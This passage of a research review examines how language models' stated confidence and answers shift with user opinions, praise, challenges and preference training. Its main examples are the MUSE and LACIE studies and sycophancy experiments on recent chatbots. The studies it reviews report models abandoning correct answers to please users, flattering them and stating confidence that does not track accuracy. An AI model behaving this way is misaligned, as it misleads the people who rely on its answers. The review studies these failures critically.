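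A stricter measure is how much better the estimates are than stating the average accuracy every time. On the conversations, ordinary estimates were hardly better. They became somewhat more informative when Sicilia and colleagues included the user's stated confidence, provided that users who claimed to be 20% or 80% sure were right that often.

Readers can't rely on a model's explanation to show that a user's suggestion influenced its answer. In a sample of one model's written explanations, only 1.5% mentioned depending on the user's suggestion. People who read the explanations found those written after a wrong suggestion about as convincing as the others.

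### Stated and internal confidence compared

Most users never see a model's probabilities, so they depend on the confidence it states. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight tasks with fixed answer options. Each model answered and rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared this rating with the probability the model had assigned to its chosen option.

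Across single questions, the average correlation was only 0.135, so one kind of confidence accounts for roughly 2% (0.135²) of the variation in the other. The correlation rose to 0.48 when the researchers first averaged both measures for each combination of model, task and prompt. Some models are higher on both measures, which produces a sizeable correlation between averages even if no model's ratings separate its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones. A user deciding whether to trust one answer needs the single-question figure.

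One reason for the weak link is that many models rate their confidence 8, 9 or 10 on nearly every answer, so the ratings can't follow changes in the models' internal probabilities. Models further trained to follow instructions also gave higher confidence ratings than their base versions, and those ratings differed from actual accuracy by an average of 29 points, compared with 19 for the base versions.

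The link was stronger for some open-ended questions. For these, the researchers sampled five answers to each question and measured how much their meanings varied. The correlation between this variation and stated confidence ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on trivia across ten instruction-trained Llama and Mistral models, and from about zero to 0.25 on questions about a passage of text.

Either kind of confidence can differ from the actual probability that an answer is right. Zhang and colleagues stress that internal probabilities are often badly calibrated too. A low correlation shows that the two measures disagree, but finding out which one better predicts whether an answer is right requires comparing both with the correct answers.

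### Praise, criticism and a talking toaster

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the user's attitude affects a model's stated confidence by adding a short remark to the start of the prompt. Some remarks were critical, such as a complaint that the last answer was full of mistakes, and others called the model a genius. A third set was irrelevant, including a sentence about discussing philosophy with a toaster. The researchers tested three models of seven or eight billion parameters and averaged the results over the eight tasks.

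| Remark before the question | Average stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.18 |

The toaster remark raised stated confidence by 0.23 points, slightly more than criticism did (0.18), although a toaster has no opinion of the model and can't be pleased or defied. It also weakened the link with internal confidence, though by less than the other remarks. This casts doubt on an audience-based explanation of the first three rows, in which praise makes the model bolder and criticism makes it defend itself, much as people bolster a position under attack.

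Most of the effect therefore seems to come from putting any extra text before the question. Approval raised confidence by 0.15 points more than irrelevant remarks did. This might be a response to praise, but Zhang and colleagues compared each kind of remark only with no remark, and they don't report whether the effects of praise and irrelevant text differed reliably. They also don't report accuracy for these prompts, so the remarks might conceivably have made the models more accurate as well as more confident.

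Extra text could raise confidence in several ways that don't involve an audience. The three models' names match the base versions on the researchers' list, which need examples in the prompt to learn the answer format. Those examples used middling confidence scores of 4 to 6. A remark placed in front may have weakened the examples' influence and let the models drift back towards the 8s and 9s they usually give. That narrower range would lower the correlation. Nobody has tested this explanation.

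The other studies share this weakness to some degree, because a prompt with the user's opinion is longer than one without it and mentions the letter B an extra time. Wang and colleagues' comparison of "I believe" with "they believe" is less affected, because both prompts name a wrong option and include someone who believes it. Another useful control would be a sentence that mentions option B without anyone endorsing it.

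### Anxious patients

In March 2025, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker asked four chatbots, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, what words such as "rare" and "common" mean when they describe a medical risk (*Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, 2025). The questions came from simulated patients, some of whom sounded anxious, and the medical condition was either mild or severe. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) cites this study as evidence that models respond to users' emotional tone rather than to the underlying data, but the study supports a narrower conclusion.

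Anxious wording made the chatbots much less likely to give a number, with the odds of leaving it out 4.63 times as high as with calm wording. Claude left out the number in 43% of its replies to anxious patients and, judging by its overall rate of 31%, in about 19% of its replies to calm ones. GPT-4o nearly always left it out, whatever the tone. Replies to anxious patients were also 69% longer.

When Jackson and colleagues required a number, the chatbots' interpretations often changed with the patient's anxiety or the severity of the condition. Similarly, the French adults took "possibly" to mean a higher chance for deafness than for insomnia. But the published results don't separate the effects of anxiety and severity or show whether the numbers rose or fell. The patients also only asked what a word meant, so they gave the chatbots no data to ignore. Leaving out a number makes an answer vaguer,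 but it doesn't show how confident the model was.

Newer models still respond to a patient's fears, though not all in the same way. Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, gave three models the records of 67 patients with unruptured brain aneurysms, for which doctors must weigh the risk of a rupture against the risk of treatment. The table shows in how many cases each model did not commit to a recommendation, based on the majority of five runs.

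| How the case was presented | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | ChatGPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical description | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient's own account, neutral | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Patient afraid of treatment | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Patient afraid of leaving it untreated | 7 | 6 | 0 |

In ten cases, Claude recommended treatment when the account was neutral but gave a noncommittal answer when the patient feared treatment. The reverse never happened. These patients hoped to be advised against treatment, and Claude didn't go that far. It acted more like the student who avoids taking a side when facing two audiences at once, except that here the conflict was between the patient's wish and the medical evidence.

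Some of this may be good practice. Doctors are supposed to consider what patients want when the options are finely balanced, even though a patient's fear doesn't change the chance of a rupture. But when fear did change a definite recommendation, the new one agreed with the hospital's specialists in ten cases and disagreed in 18. Narayan and colleagues recorded the models' recommendations and wording but no probabilities, so the models may have estimated the same risks and changed only their advice.

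### A reviewer whose views the model does not know

The prompts in all of these experiments revealed the audience's views, or at least an obvious wish or mood. People benefited most when they learned, before deciding, that they would have to justify their reasoning to someone whose views they didn't know. The equivalent for a model would be a prompt saying that a person will review its reasoning, without giving that person's opinion. Searches found no direct test of this, although one may exist.

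The closest result concerns a different task. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers asked six models to identify which answer a teenager wrote. Adding an "audience-awareness sentence" helped GPT-5.6 Sol a great deal but made no measurable difference to the three weakest models. This is at most indirect evidence about accountability. The least accurate and most confident of the six models also explained its mistakes fluently and in detail, so the quality of a model's reasons may be a poor way to judge such a test.

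A proper test could borrow the design of the 1989 experiment. Some prompts would mention no reviewer, some a reviewer whose views are not stated, and others a reviewer who favours a particular answer. Another group of prompts would contain an irrelevant sentence of the same length, to rule out the effect of simply adding text. Researchers would record accuracy, stated confidence and internal confidence in every condition.

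Researchers would also have to control how much the model writes before it answers. A model told that its answer will be reviewed might write out more reasoning, which could improve the answer even if the reviewer's views made no difference. Accountability is supposed to work on people partly by making them think harder, so researchers should run the test both with and without a fixed length for the reasoning.

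It is also unclear whether a reviewer's preferences can be unknown to a model. Training on people's preferences may have taught it to produce what reviewers tend to like, such as a confident tone or a balanced answer. If so, it could do that instead of checking its own reasoning for flaws. And a model may lack the stake in the verdict that Hall and colleagues consider necessary for accountability.

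## Language models challenged after they have answered

After a model answers, its answer stays in the conversation, and the user may dispute it in the next message. People who have taken a position and expect to defend it tend towards defensive bolstering. A model could do the same, or it could give way.

Models have often changed their answers under slight pressure. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?". Newer results look better, though the tasks differ. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "are you sure?" and 15% to 34% when given a false counter-claim.

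How a model responds to a challenge depends on what the challenge contains. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 200 trivia questions and then varied only the user's reply. The model first answered 119 correctly. When the user just asked it to answer again, it dropped 5 of these correct answers and fixed none of its 81 errors. When the user said "I think that's wrong" without suggesting another answer, it dropped 71 correct answers and fixed 12 errors. When the user named a plausible wrong answer but did not say the model was mistaken, it dropped 77 correct answers. Saying the answer was wrong without offering another seems to have led the model to change its answers without checking them.

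### Measuring doubt before the challenge

A model that was already unsure of its answer has more reason to change it. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) therefore measured each model's uncertainty before suggesting a different answer. They call the method MUSE (Measuring Uncertainty in Sycophancy Evaluation).

They asked each model the same multiple-choice question many times, 100 for six open models and 50 for GPT-5.4, and calculated the entropy of its answers:

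*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*)

Here *p*(*a*) is the share of samples in which the model gave answer *a*, and the sum runs over all the answers. If every sample gives the same answer, the entropy is 0. If 80% of the samples give one answer and 20% another, the entropy is −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2), or about 0.72 bits. An even split over four answers gives 2 bits.

Each question had four options, including the correct one. After the model chose one, the researchers offered a fifth option, which was always wrong, and told the model to decide between its original answer and the new one. The table shows how often five of the models switched on economics questions.

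| Model | All questions | Samples unanimous | Samples divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.9% | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.7% | 20.0% | 60.6% |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 19.8% | 13.5% | 40.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 7.8% | 5.6% | 12.4% |

All five models switched more often when their samples had been divided, but some of these rates are based on few questions. Llama's overall rate of 9.9% is very close to its rate on unanimous questions, which implies that its samples were divided on only about 4% of the 844 questions, or roughly 35. GPT-5.4's samples were divided on about 30 of its 300 questions. Because unanimous questions were much more common, they still accounted for about two thirds of each model's switches.

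Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found much the same in newer commercial models. They asked eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to judge 240 short moral stories. To exclude changes that would have happened anyway, they compared each challenged conversation with a copy that had the challenge deleted. Across ten of the models, a user's fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on stories where the model's own 21 samples were divided than on stories where they all agreed. But in the three models that this opinion moved most, about half of the total effect again came from the unanimous stories. The opinion did not move Claude Opus 5 on either kind of story.

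### Is it sycophancy to switch from a unanimous answer?

Guo and colleagues call switching answers at zero entropy "pure sycophancy". They reason that if a model is certain of its answer, only pressure from the user can make it switch. Their own experiment gives several reasons to doubt this.

The rates in the table come from a neutral prompt that put hardly any pressure on the model. The prompt told the model to consider an alternative option, and nobody in the conversation said the option was right, so a model that switched may be easily distracted but wasn't agreeing with anyone.

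The model also gave its unanimous answers before it had seen the fifth option, which it might have chosen if it had been offered from the start. In a further test, the researchers identified the wrong answer each model chose most often from the full list of ten, left it out of the first question, and then suggested it. Models switched more often than they did for random suggestions, even when their samples had been unanimous. Some may just have been switching to an answer they would have chosen at first if it had been available.

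Repeated agreement does not prove certainty either. Even after 100 identical samples, the chance of a different answer next time could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For the 21 samples in the moral stories, Huang and Zhang put this limit at 13%. A model can also be consistently wrong. Sampling measures how reliably the model gives an answer, but it is weak evidence of how good the model's reasons are.

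The results on other subjects support this objection. When their samples were unanimous, the seven models switched an average of 10% of the time in economics but 29% in medical diagnosis. A habit of pleasing the user does not, by itself, obviously explain why they switched about three times as often on medical questions. Unanimity may be weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the questions are hard. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones.

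Guo and colleagues are still right that researchers shouldn't count every change of answer as sycophancy. Separating out the divided samples is a good start, but the remaining changes include both sycophancy and changes made for other reasons.

### When an expert suggests the other answer

The researchers also varied who backed the fifth option. In the assertive version, the user said "I believe the correct answer is" and named the new option. In the expert version, the user reported that an attending physician or a panel of senior economists had just reviewed the question and suggested the new option.

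Models generally switched answers least after the neutral prompt and most after the expert one. On economics questions, expert backing made Mistral and Qwen switch more even when all their sampled answers had agreed. For GPT-5.4, it changed only how much switching rose with uncertainty. A sensible person treats expert advice in roughly this way, relying on it more when unsure. An expert panel's opinion is also good evidence, so switching more after hearing it need not be sycophancy.

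Two differences in design may explain why these results seem to conflict with the experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which a user's claimed expertise had almost no effect. In those experiments, users gave their opinion before the model answered and claimed the expertise for themselves, whereas in MUSE the user quoted somebody else after the model had answered. The second difference may matter more, since Wang and colleagues also found that expertise had an effect when the opinion belonged to a third person. To settle this, researchers would have to vary the timing and whose expertise is claimed separately, in the same models.

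### Giving way to a correct objection

All the suggestions in MUSE were wrong, so switching to one could never improve an answer. Huang and Zhang also tested six models on arithmetic problems in which the model's first answer could be right or wrong. The models had to follow two counters through several rounds of a small program and say whether one of the counters had passed a threshold.

When the user stated the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, seemingly because it redid the calculation. It showed new calculations in 15% of its replies when nobody challenged it, and in 70% to 91% after four of the six civil challenges. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with new calculations ended on the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any work, and it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.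 A benchmark that reports only how often a model changes its answer would count both behaviours as the same fault.

Of the responses in these experiments, Sonnet's most resembles the careful thought that accountability can produce in people, although nobody had asked it to justify anything. Such a response also depends on having room to reason. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that a bare challenge acts as useful feedback when the model can reason before it answers again. MUSE required a direct answer, so its models had little chance to discover that the new option was wrong.

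### How seeing its own answer affects a model

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how sure a model was before and after a challenge, which counting how often it changes its answer doesn't show. They used a procedure that would be impossible with people, recording the model's answer and then hiding it from the model in half of the conditions.

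The researchers mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities. They estimated its internal confidence from the probabilities it gave to the letters labelling the two options, adjusted to match its accuracy. They then invented an adviser, which they described to Gemma as another language model with an accuracy between 50% and 100%. They told Gemma that the adviser had chosen the same answer or the other one, or they withheld the adviser's answer. Gemma could see its own first answer in some versions, and in others the researchers replaced it with "xx".

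Gemma changed its initial answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible to it and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 39.2% of the time with the answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden.

To judge whether these reactions were reasonable, Kumaran and colleagues compared them with those of an ideal observer who combines the model's initial confidence with the adviser's accuracy. Suppose the model is 80% sure and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The ideal confidence in the first answer is then (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63%, so the model should become less sure but keep its answer. The table shows how far Gemma's confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal, in percentage points.

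| Adviser | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Answer withheld | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

Seeing its own answer made Gemma overconfident by 21 points, although the answer gave it no new information. When it could not see the answer and the adviser disagreed, its confidence fell far too much. On average, it reacted to disagreement 2.58 times as strongly as the ideal observer would, and to agreement 1.1 times as strongly.

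An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is no better than chance, so the ideal observer would ignore it. But when Gemma's initial answer was hidden, Gemma followed such an adviser more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. For an adviser with 70% accuracy, the cutoff should have been 70% but was 96%.

In an ordinary conversation, however, a model can see what it has said. When Gemma could see its first answer, the two errors largely cancelled out, and it ended up slightly too confident in that answer despite the criticism. The underconfidence in the paper's title therefore appeared only when the answer was hidden, though Kumaran and colleagues calculate that Gemma still weighted disagreement about twice as heavily as it should have when the answer was visible.

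Gemma did not simply repeat whatever answer it could see. It changed a planted wrong answer to a very easy question, which of two numbers is even, 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. The source also mattered, because when Gemma was told that the visible answer came from another model, it switched 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). GPT-4o and o1-preview were also less likely to change answers they could see. All of these are older models. The adviser was supposedly another machine, so the experiment shows the effect of commitment and disagreement without a human audience.

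### One answer, two supposed authors

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested the effect of authorship more directly in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They took questions from the academic test MMLU and placed each of the four options, right or wrong, either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message. Then they asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct. Because the researchers supplied the answers, any difference in its estimates can't be due to the model's own answers being better.

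They measured confidence in three ways. They asked the model whether the answer was correct and read the probability it gave to the word "true", asked it for a percentage, or asked it for a phrase from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to a number. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more confident models were in an answer that appeared to be their own.

| Measure | Six open models, average | GPT-5.2 |
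|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Verbal scale | 26.8 | 22.2 |

Only one of the four options could be right, so a model's confidence in them should have added up to 100%. When the answers were in the user's message, the average total across the open models was between 135% and 243%, depending on the measure. When they were in the model's own reply, it was between 198% and 315%.

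Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast this with sycophancy, since a sycophantic model should have more confidence in the user's answer than in its own. But the user's message in their prompts only presented a question "with answer", without claiming to believe the answer. One version also asked the model to rate "your answer", while the other asked it to rate "the answer". The experiment shows that models favour answers credited to them over answers credited to nobody in particular, but it doesn't show what happens when a user clearly believes the other answer.

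As a remedy, the researchers suggest moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking the model how sure it is. In the main test, this reduced the average calibration error by 10 to 26 points, depending on the measure. That probably overstates the benefit, because three quarters of the answers were wrong by design, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have reduced the error. On an open-ended version of the same questions, the improvement was 6 to 18 points.

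Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, concludes that a model's verbal confidence mainly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer, while its token probabilities are more closely related to whether the answer is right. Readiness to commit may therefore be part of the reason stated confidence is high after an answer.

### Confidence drift without a challenge

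If giving an answer makes a model more confident in it, that confidence might keep rising as the conversation goes on. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, predicted this and tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each model gave a first answer, then received four follow-up messages that neither agreed nor disagreed, such as a request for more detail. The table shows the change in stated confidence from the first turn to the fifth, in percentage points.

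| Model | Factual | Technical | Open-ended | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −9.4 | −3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +2.6 | +0.7 |

Only Claude's overall change in confidence was statistically significant, and it was a decrease rather than the predicted increase. The paper gives two different test results for Gemini, neither significant. Nearly all of Claude's drop came from open-ended questions, where its confidence fell from about 87% to 78%. On factual questions, all three models were already almost completely certain, which left little room for an increase.

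This is weak evidence, because each model answered only 15 questions in this condition, five of each type. One of the supposedly neutral follow-ups also asked what the model was most and least confident about, which encourages it to look for something to doubt.

Harshavardhan also reports that staying in one conversation interfered with calibration, but the figures are hard to believe. Gemini's calibration error reportedly fell from 0.327 to 0.005 when it answered the same questions again in a fresh conversation. It can't have learned anything in between, because nothing carries over to a fresh conversation. The scoring is a more likely cause, especially since the large changes came mainly from open-ended questions, which have no single correct answer.

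Tran's larger experiment gives another reason not to read much into a small drift in stated confidence. When the user told Qwen2.5-7B that its answer was correct and asked for it again, the model's stated confidence fell by 10 points, the same as when the user only asked it to answer again. The probability it gave to the words of its answer rose by 14 points in both cases. Other models did not show this fall, and Phi-4's stated confidence rose. Qwen's stated confidence seems to have depended partly on the length of the conversation, and a researcher who recorded only that measure would have mistaken the fall for growing doubt.

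### Whether models bolster

Kumaran and colleagues compare the extra confidence models have in their own answers to choice-supportive bias, people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it. The effect also looks like the first half of defensive bolstering, but choice-supportive bias describes it better because it doesn't require an audience. Gemma's confidence rose by 21 points when it was merely shown its own answer, with no critic and no advice. By contrast, in the 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, taking a position made people's thinking clearly simpler only if they also expected to defend it.

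Models' behaviour under challenge fits bolstering even less well, since bolstering should make someone who has taken a position harder to move than someone who hasn't. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested the same sentence, "I think the answer is X", before and after open models had answered. Trained chat versions followed the sentence on 12% to 52% of the questions they knew when it came before their answer, and on 61% to 100% of questions when it came after. The second range includes questions they didn't know, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that having answered made the models more resistant. Most of the models were also no less likely to give up answers they had been more certain of. Qwen2.5 was an exception, and gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

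Bolstering also works through reasons, but a model's own reasons seem to help it only a little. Huang and Zhang inserted a verdict into the conversation, either alone or with the model's own rationale, and then had the user state an opposing opinion. On average over nine models, the rationale reduced the effect of that opinion by only 3 percentage points. Much of this protection remained when they replaced the rationale with claims of careful thought that were just as long but contained no argument.

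Defensive bolstering describes these models poorly. They overrate an answer when the conversation shows that they gave it, but many still abandon it when a user objects. Researchers could test for bolstering more directly by asking a model to list considerations after it has answered, and telling it in only some conversations that a critic will read its defence. If models bolster as people do, those told about the critic should list more reasons for their answer and fewer against it.

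## Language models trained on a listener's reactions

Developers train chat models on human preferences, so people influence a model's answers long before a user objects to one in conversation. Typically, raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and training makes answers like the chosen ones more likely. The raters are an audience whose approval training rewards. If they like answers that sound sure or agree with them, the model will learn to give such answers, even when the answers are wrong.

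Training on raters' reactions favours overconfidence more when raters miss more mistakes. Suppose a model is wrong 40% of the time. A confident answer earns 1 point, or nothing if the rater notices a mistake, and a hedged answer always earns 0.7. If raters notice every mistake, confident answers earn 0.6 on average, so hedging scores higher. If they notice only half, confident answers earn 0.8, so the model scores higher by always sounding sure. The forecasting tournament avoided this problem because its organisers knew how each question had turned out before they scored the forecasts.

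Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, cite earlier research in which models trained on human feedback were worse calibrated than models without such training. The earlier researchers attributed this to preference data that penalised hedging. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, mention another possible cause, the text that models first learn from, which includes online forums where people who ask questions sound sure and people who answer them often hedge.

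### Why this is not accountability

Unlike accountability, preference training affects a model's answers whether or not the model expects an audience. The rater chooses after the model has answered, so the choice can only change later answers. Nobody needs to ask the model for its reasons, and the model doesn't learn of the audience at any particular point, so the distinction between predecisional and post-hoc accountability doesn't apply.

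Training on a listener's reactions also has longer-lasting effects than expecting an audience does. A person who expects questions from a stranger can think harder about one issue and stop once the stranger has gone, but a model made agreeable by training tends to stay agreeable even in conversations that nobody will rate. The model is like a waiter who has gradually learned from tips which remarks customers enjoy and now makes them out of habit.

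### Rewarding a listener's good judgment

In 2024, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to use an audience to improve calibration. Their method, LACIE, trains a "speaker" model on the reactions of a "listener" model. Both were Mistral 7B, a small open model. The researchers had the speaker answer 10,000 trivia questions with known answers, ten times each, and express its confidence each time. They then deleted the answer from each reply and showed the rest to the listener, which had to judge mainly by how confident the reply sounded. The listener gave a probability of accepting each reply, and the researchers counted anything above 66%, the median, as acceptance.

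They ranked the possible results as follows.

| Speaker's answer | Listener accepts | Listener rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Best | Middle |
| Wrong | Worst | Best |

The researchers used this ranking to build about 14,000 pairs of replies, with both replies in a pair answering the same question. Training made the better reply in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

One test question asked which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from Coolio's song "Gangsta's Paradise". The answer is *Dangerous Minds*. The untrained model confidently answered *I'm Your Woman*, while the trained one answered that it was a Batman film but added that it wasn't too sure. Suppose these replies had formed a training pair, and the listener had given the confident one an 80% chance of acceptance and the hesitant one 30%. Both are wrong, so training would have favoured the Batman reply, which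 the listener would have rejected, over the confident reply, which it would have accepted. A hesitant reply that named *Dangerous Minds* would have ranked between them.

Ordinary preference training rewards the model whenever the audience approves, but LACIE rewards a wrong answer only if the listener rejects it. The model also can't succeed by agreeing with the listener, because the listener has expressed no opinion. Training on correctness alone would not teach the model to hedge its wrong answers, because it gives no reason to prefer one wrong answer to another.

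### What changed for listeners

The researchers then tested LACIE on people. Five crowdworkers played a trivia game in which they accepted or rejected each answer from a "teammate". The answers came from Mistral, either before or after LACIE training. The researchers left out questions the workers could already answer.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 (84%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
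| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 (76%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |

Before the model was trained, people accepted its wrong answers almost as often as its right ones. After training, they accepted 17 wrong answers instead of 32, a statistically significant drop of 47%. Both versions of the model gave 37 right answers, so people judged better because of how the answers were worded rather than because the model was more accurate. Some wrong answers were probably easy to reject, since the trained model often answered that it didn't know.

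People rejected only one more right answer than before, but with 37 right answers from each version, a real increase of ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected. The tests with the listener model, which covered 1,000 new questions and six models, suggest that training can cause substantially more right answers to be rejected. The "chat" models in the table, unlike the "base" ones, have had further training to follow instructions. Each cell gives the figures before and after LACIE.

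| Model | Right answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right | Questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 76% → 55% | 56% → 69% | 1% → 25% |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 58% → 50% | 52% → 67% | 14% → 29% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 40% → 37% | 55% → 70% | 13% → 35% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 98% → 83% | 64% → 70% | 3% → 8% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 30% → 40% | 58% → 84% | 13% → 33% |
| Llama 3 70B, chat | 98% → 87% | 76% → 79% | 2% → 5% |

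In five of the six models, the listener accepted a smaller share of the right answers after training. The ranking encourages this because it places accepting a wrong answer below rejecting a right one. A model can also stop giving correct answers that it gave before training. Mistral originally named "Upside Down" when asked which number-one single came from Diana Ross's album *Diana*, but after training it said it was unfamiliar with her work.

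The listener became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Averaged over the three base models, the chance that it rated a random right answer above a random wrong one rose from about 55% to 75%. Training on correctness alone raised it only to 62%, so about two thirds of the gain came from including the listener.

The LACIE researchers compared only the short final answer with the correct one, so a right answer backed by an invented detail would still count as a success in these numbers. They also found that the trained model could be rude when it was sure. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered "December" with 100% confidence and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh."

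### Whether hedges have become more reliable

Newer models still use hedges inconsistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They estimated each model's internal confidence from its repeated answers, then averaged that confidence across the claims that used the same hedge. For example, if a model's claims containing "I think" held up in an average of 70% of repeated answers, they took "I think" to mean 70% for that model.

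These meanings were fairly stable within one set of questions. When the researchers used them to predict the model's confidence on new questions from the same set, the predictions were off by 8 to 16 points on average. For questions from a different set, they were off by 12 to 29 points.

Most models' expressions ranked in a similar order of confidence from one set to another, but largely because the models were more confident when they didn't hedge. For Qwen3 32B, the correlation between rankings was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. So readers can learn something from whether this model hedges, but much less from whether it says "perhaps" or "probably".

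These results show that the problem LACIE addressed has persisted in much stronger models. They don't test whether LACIE helps, because none of these models were trained with it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found some evidence that the training carries over to other questions. They tested Mistral on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and LACIE training raised the share of truthful answers from 27% to 55%. Part of this gain came from not answering, because "I don't know" counts as truthful. The share of informative answers fell from 99% to 90%.

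### What people reward

Preference training causes most of these problems because people's preferences depend on how advice is worded as well as whether it is accurate. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read an AI's response to someone else's conflict, and in the other they discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot. People whose AI took their side rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. They also became surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

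Cheng and colleagues argue that training language models on users' immediate satisfaction will favour sycophancy, and probably already has. But their comparison exaggerates how much people reward flattery. In the live conversations, the researchers instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so people may have disliked being condemned more than they enjoyed being praised.

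Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary GPT-5.4-mini chatbot, given no special instructions, with versions told to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. They tested each version's accuracy on general-knowledge questions without pressure, and on TruthfulQA while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong or alternative answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed policies, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. The last two columns show how much higher people rated each version than the objective one on a five-point scale.

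| Version | Accuracy, no pressure | Accuracy after challenges | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | – | – |
| No instructions | 54% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

All four versions had about the same knowledge, but the objective one was far better at sticking to correct answers under pressure. People still found it less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the uninstructed version. They didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the uninstructed one, but that version was already quite agreeable. In a test of opinions about language research, it agreed with the user 72% of the time, and the objective version 55%.

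These ratings give developers a reason to avoid the objective version, but not to make a chatbot more sycophantic than it already is. They also don't show that people prefer false answers, because the policy questions had no right answer and participants never saw how the versions did on the factual tests. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that people may have objected to the objective version's tone rather than its disagreement. Participants became less confident in 14% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 4% with the uninstructed version.

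Sounding certain may make a speaker more persuasive. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz while a partner argued for either the right or the wrong answer. The partner was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek v3, or a human who earned money for persuading them. Relative to message length, the human persuaders used hedging words about 40% more often than the models. Quiz takers chose their partner's answer 68% of the time when the partner was Claude and 60% when it was a human.

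The difference in hedging doesn't seem to explain this advantage, because persuaders who hedged less were no more successful. Persuaders who used more emphatic words, such as "absolutely" and "completely", did succeed more often. But emphasis can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek used emphatic words more often than Claude and was less persuasive overall. The word counts were exploratory and ignored context, and the list of hedges included ordinary words such as "about" and "should".

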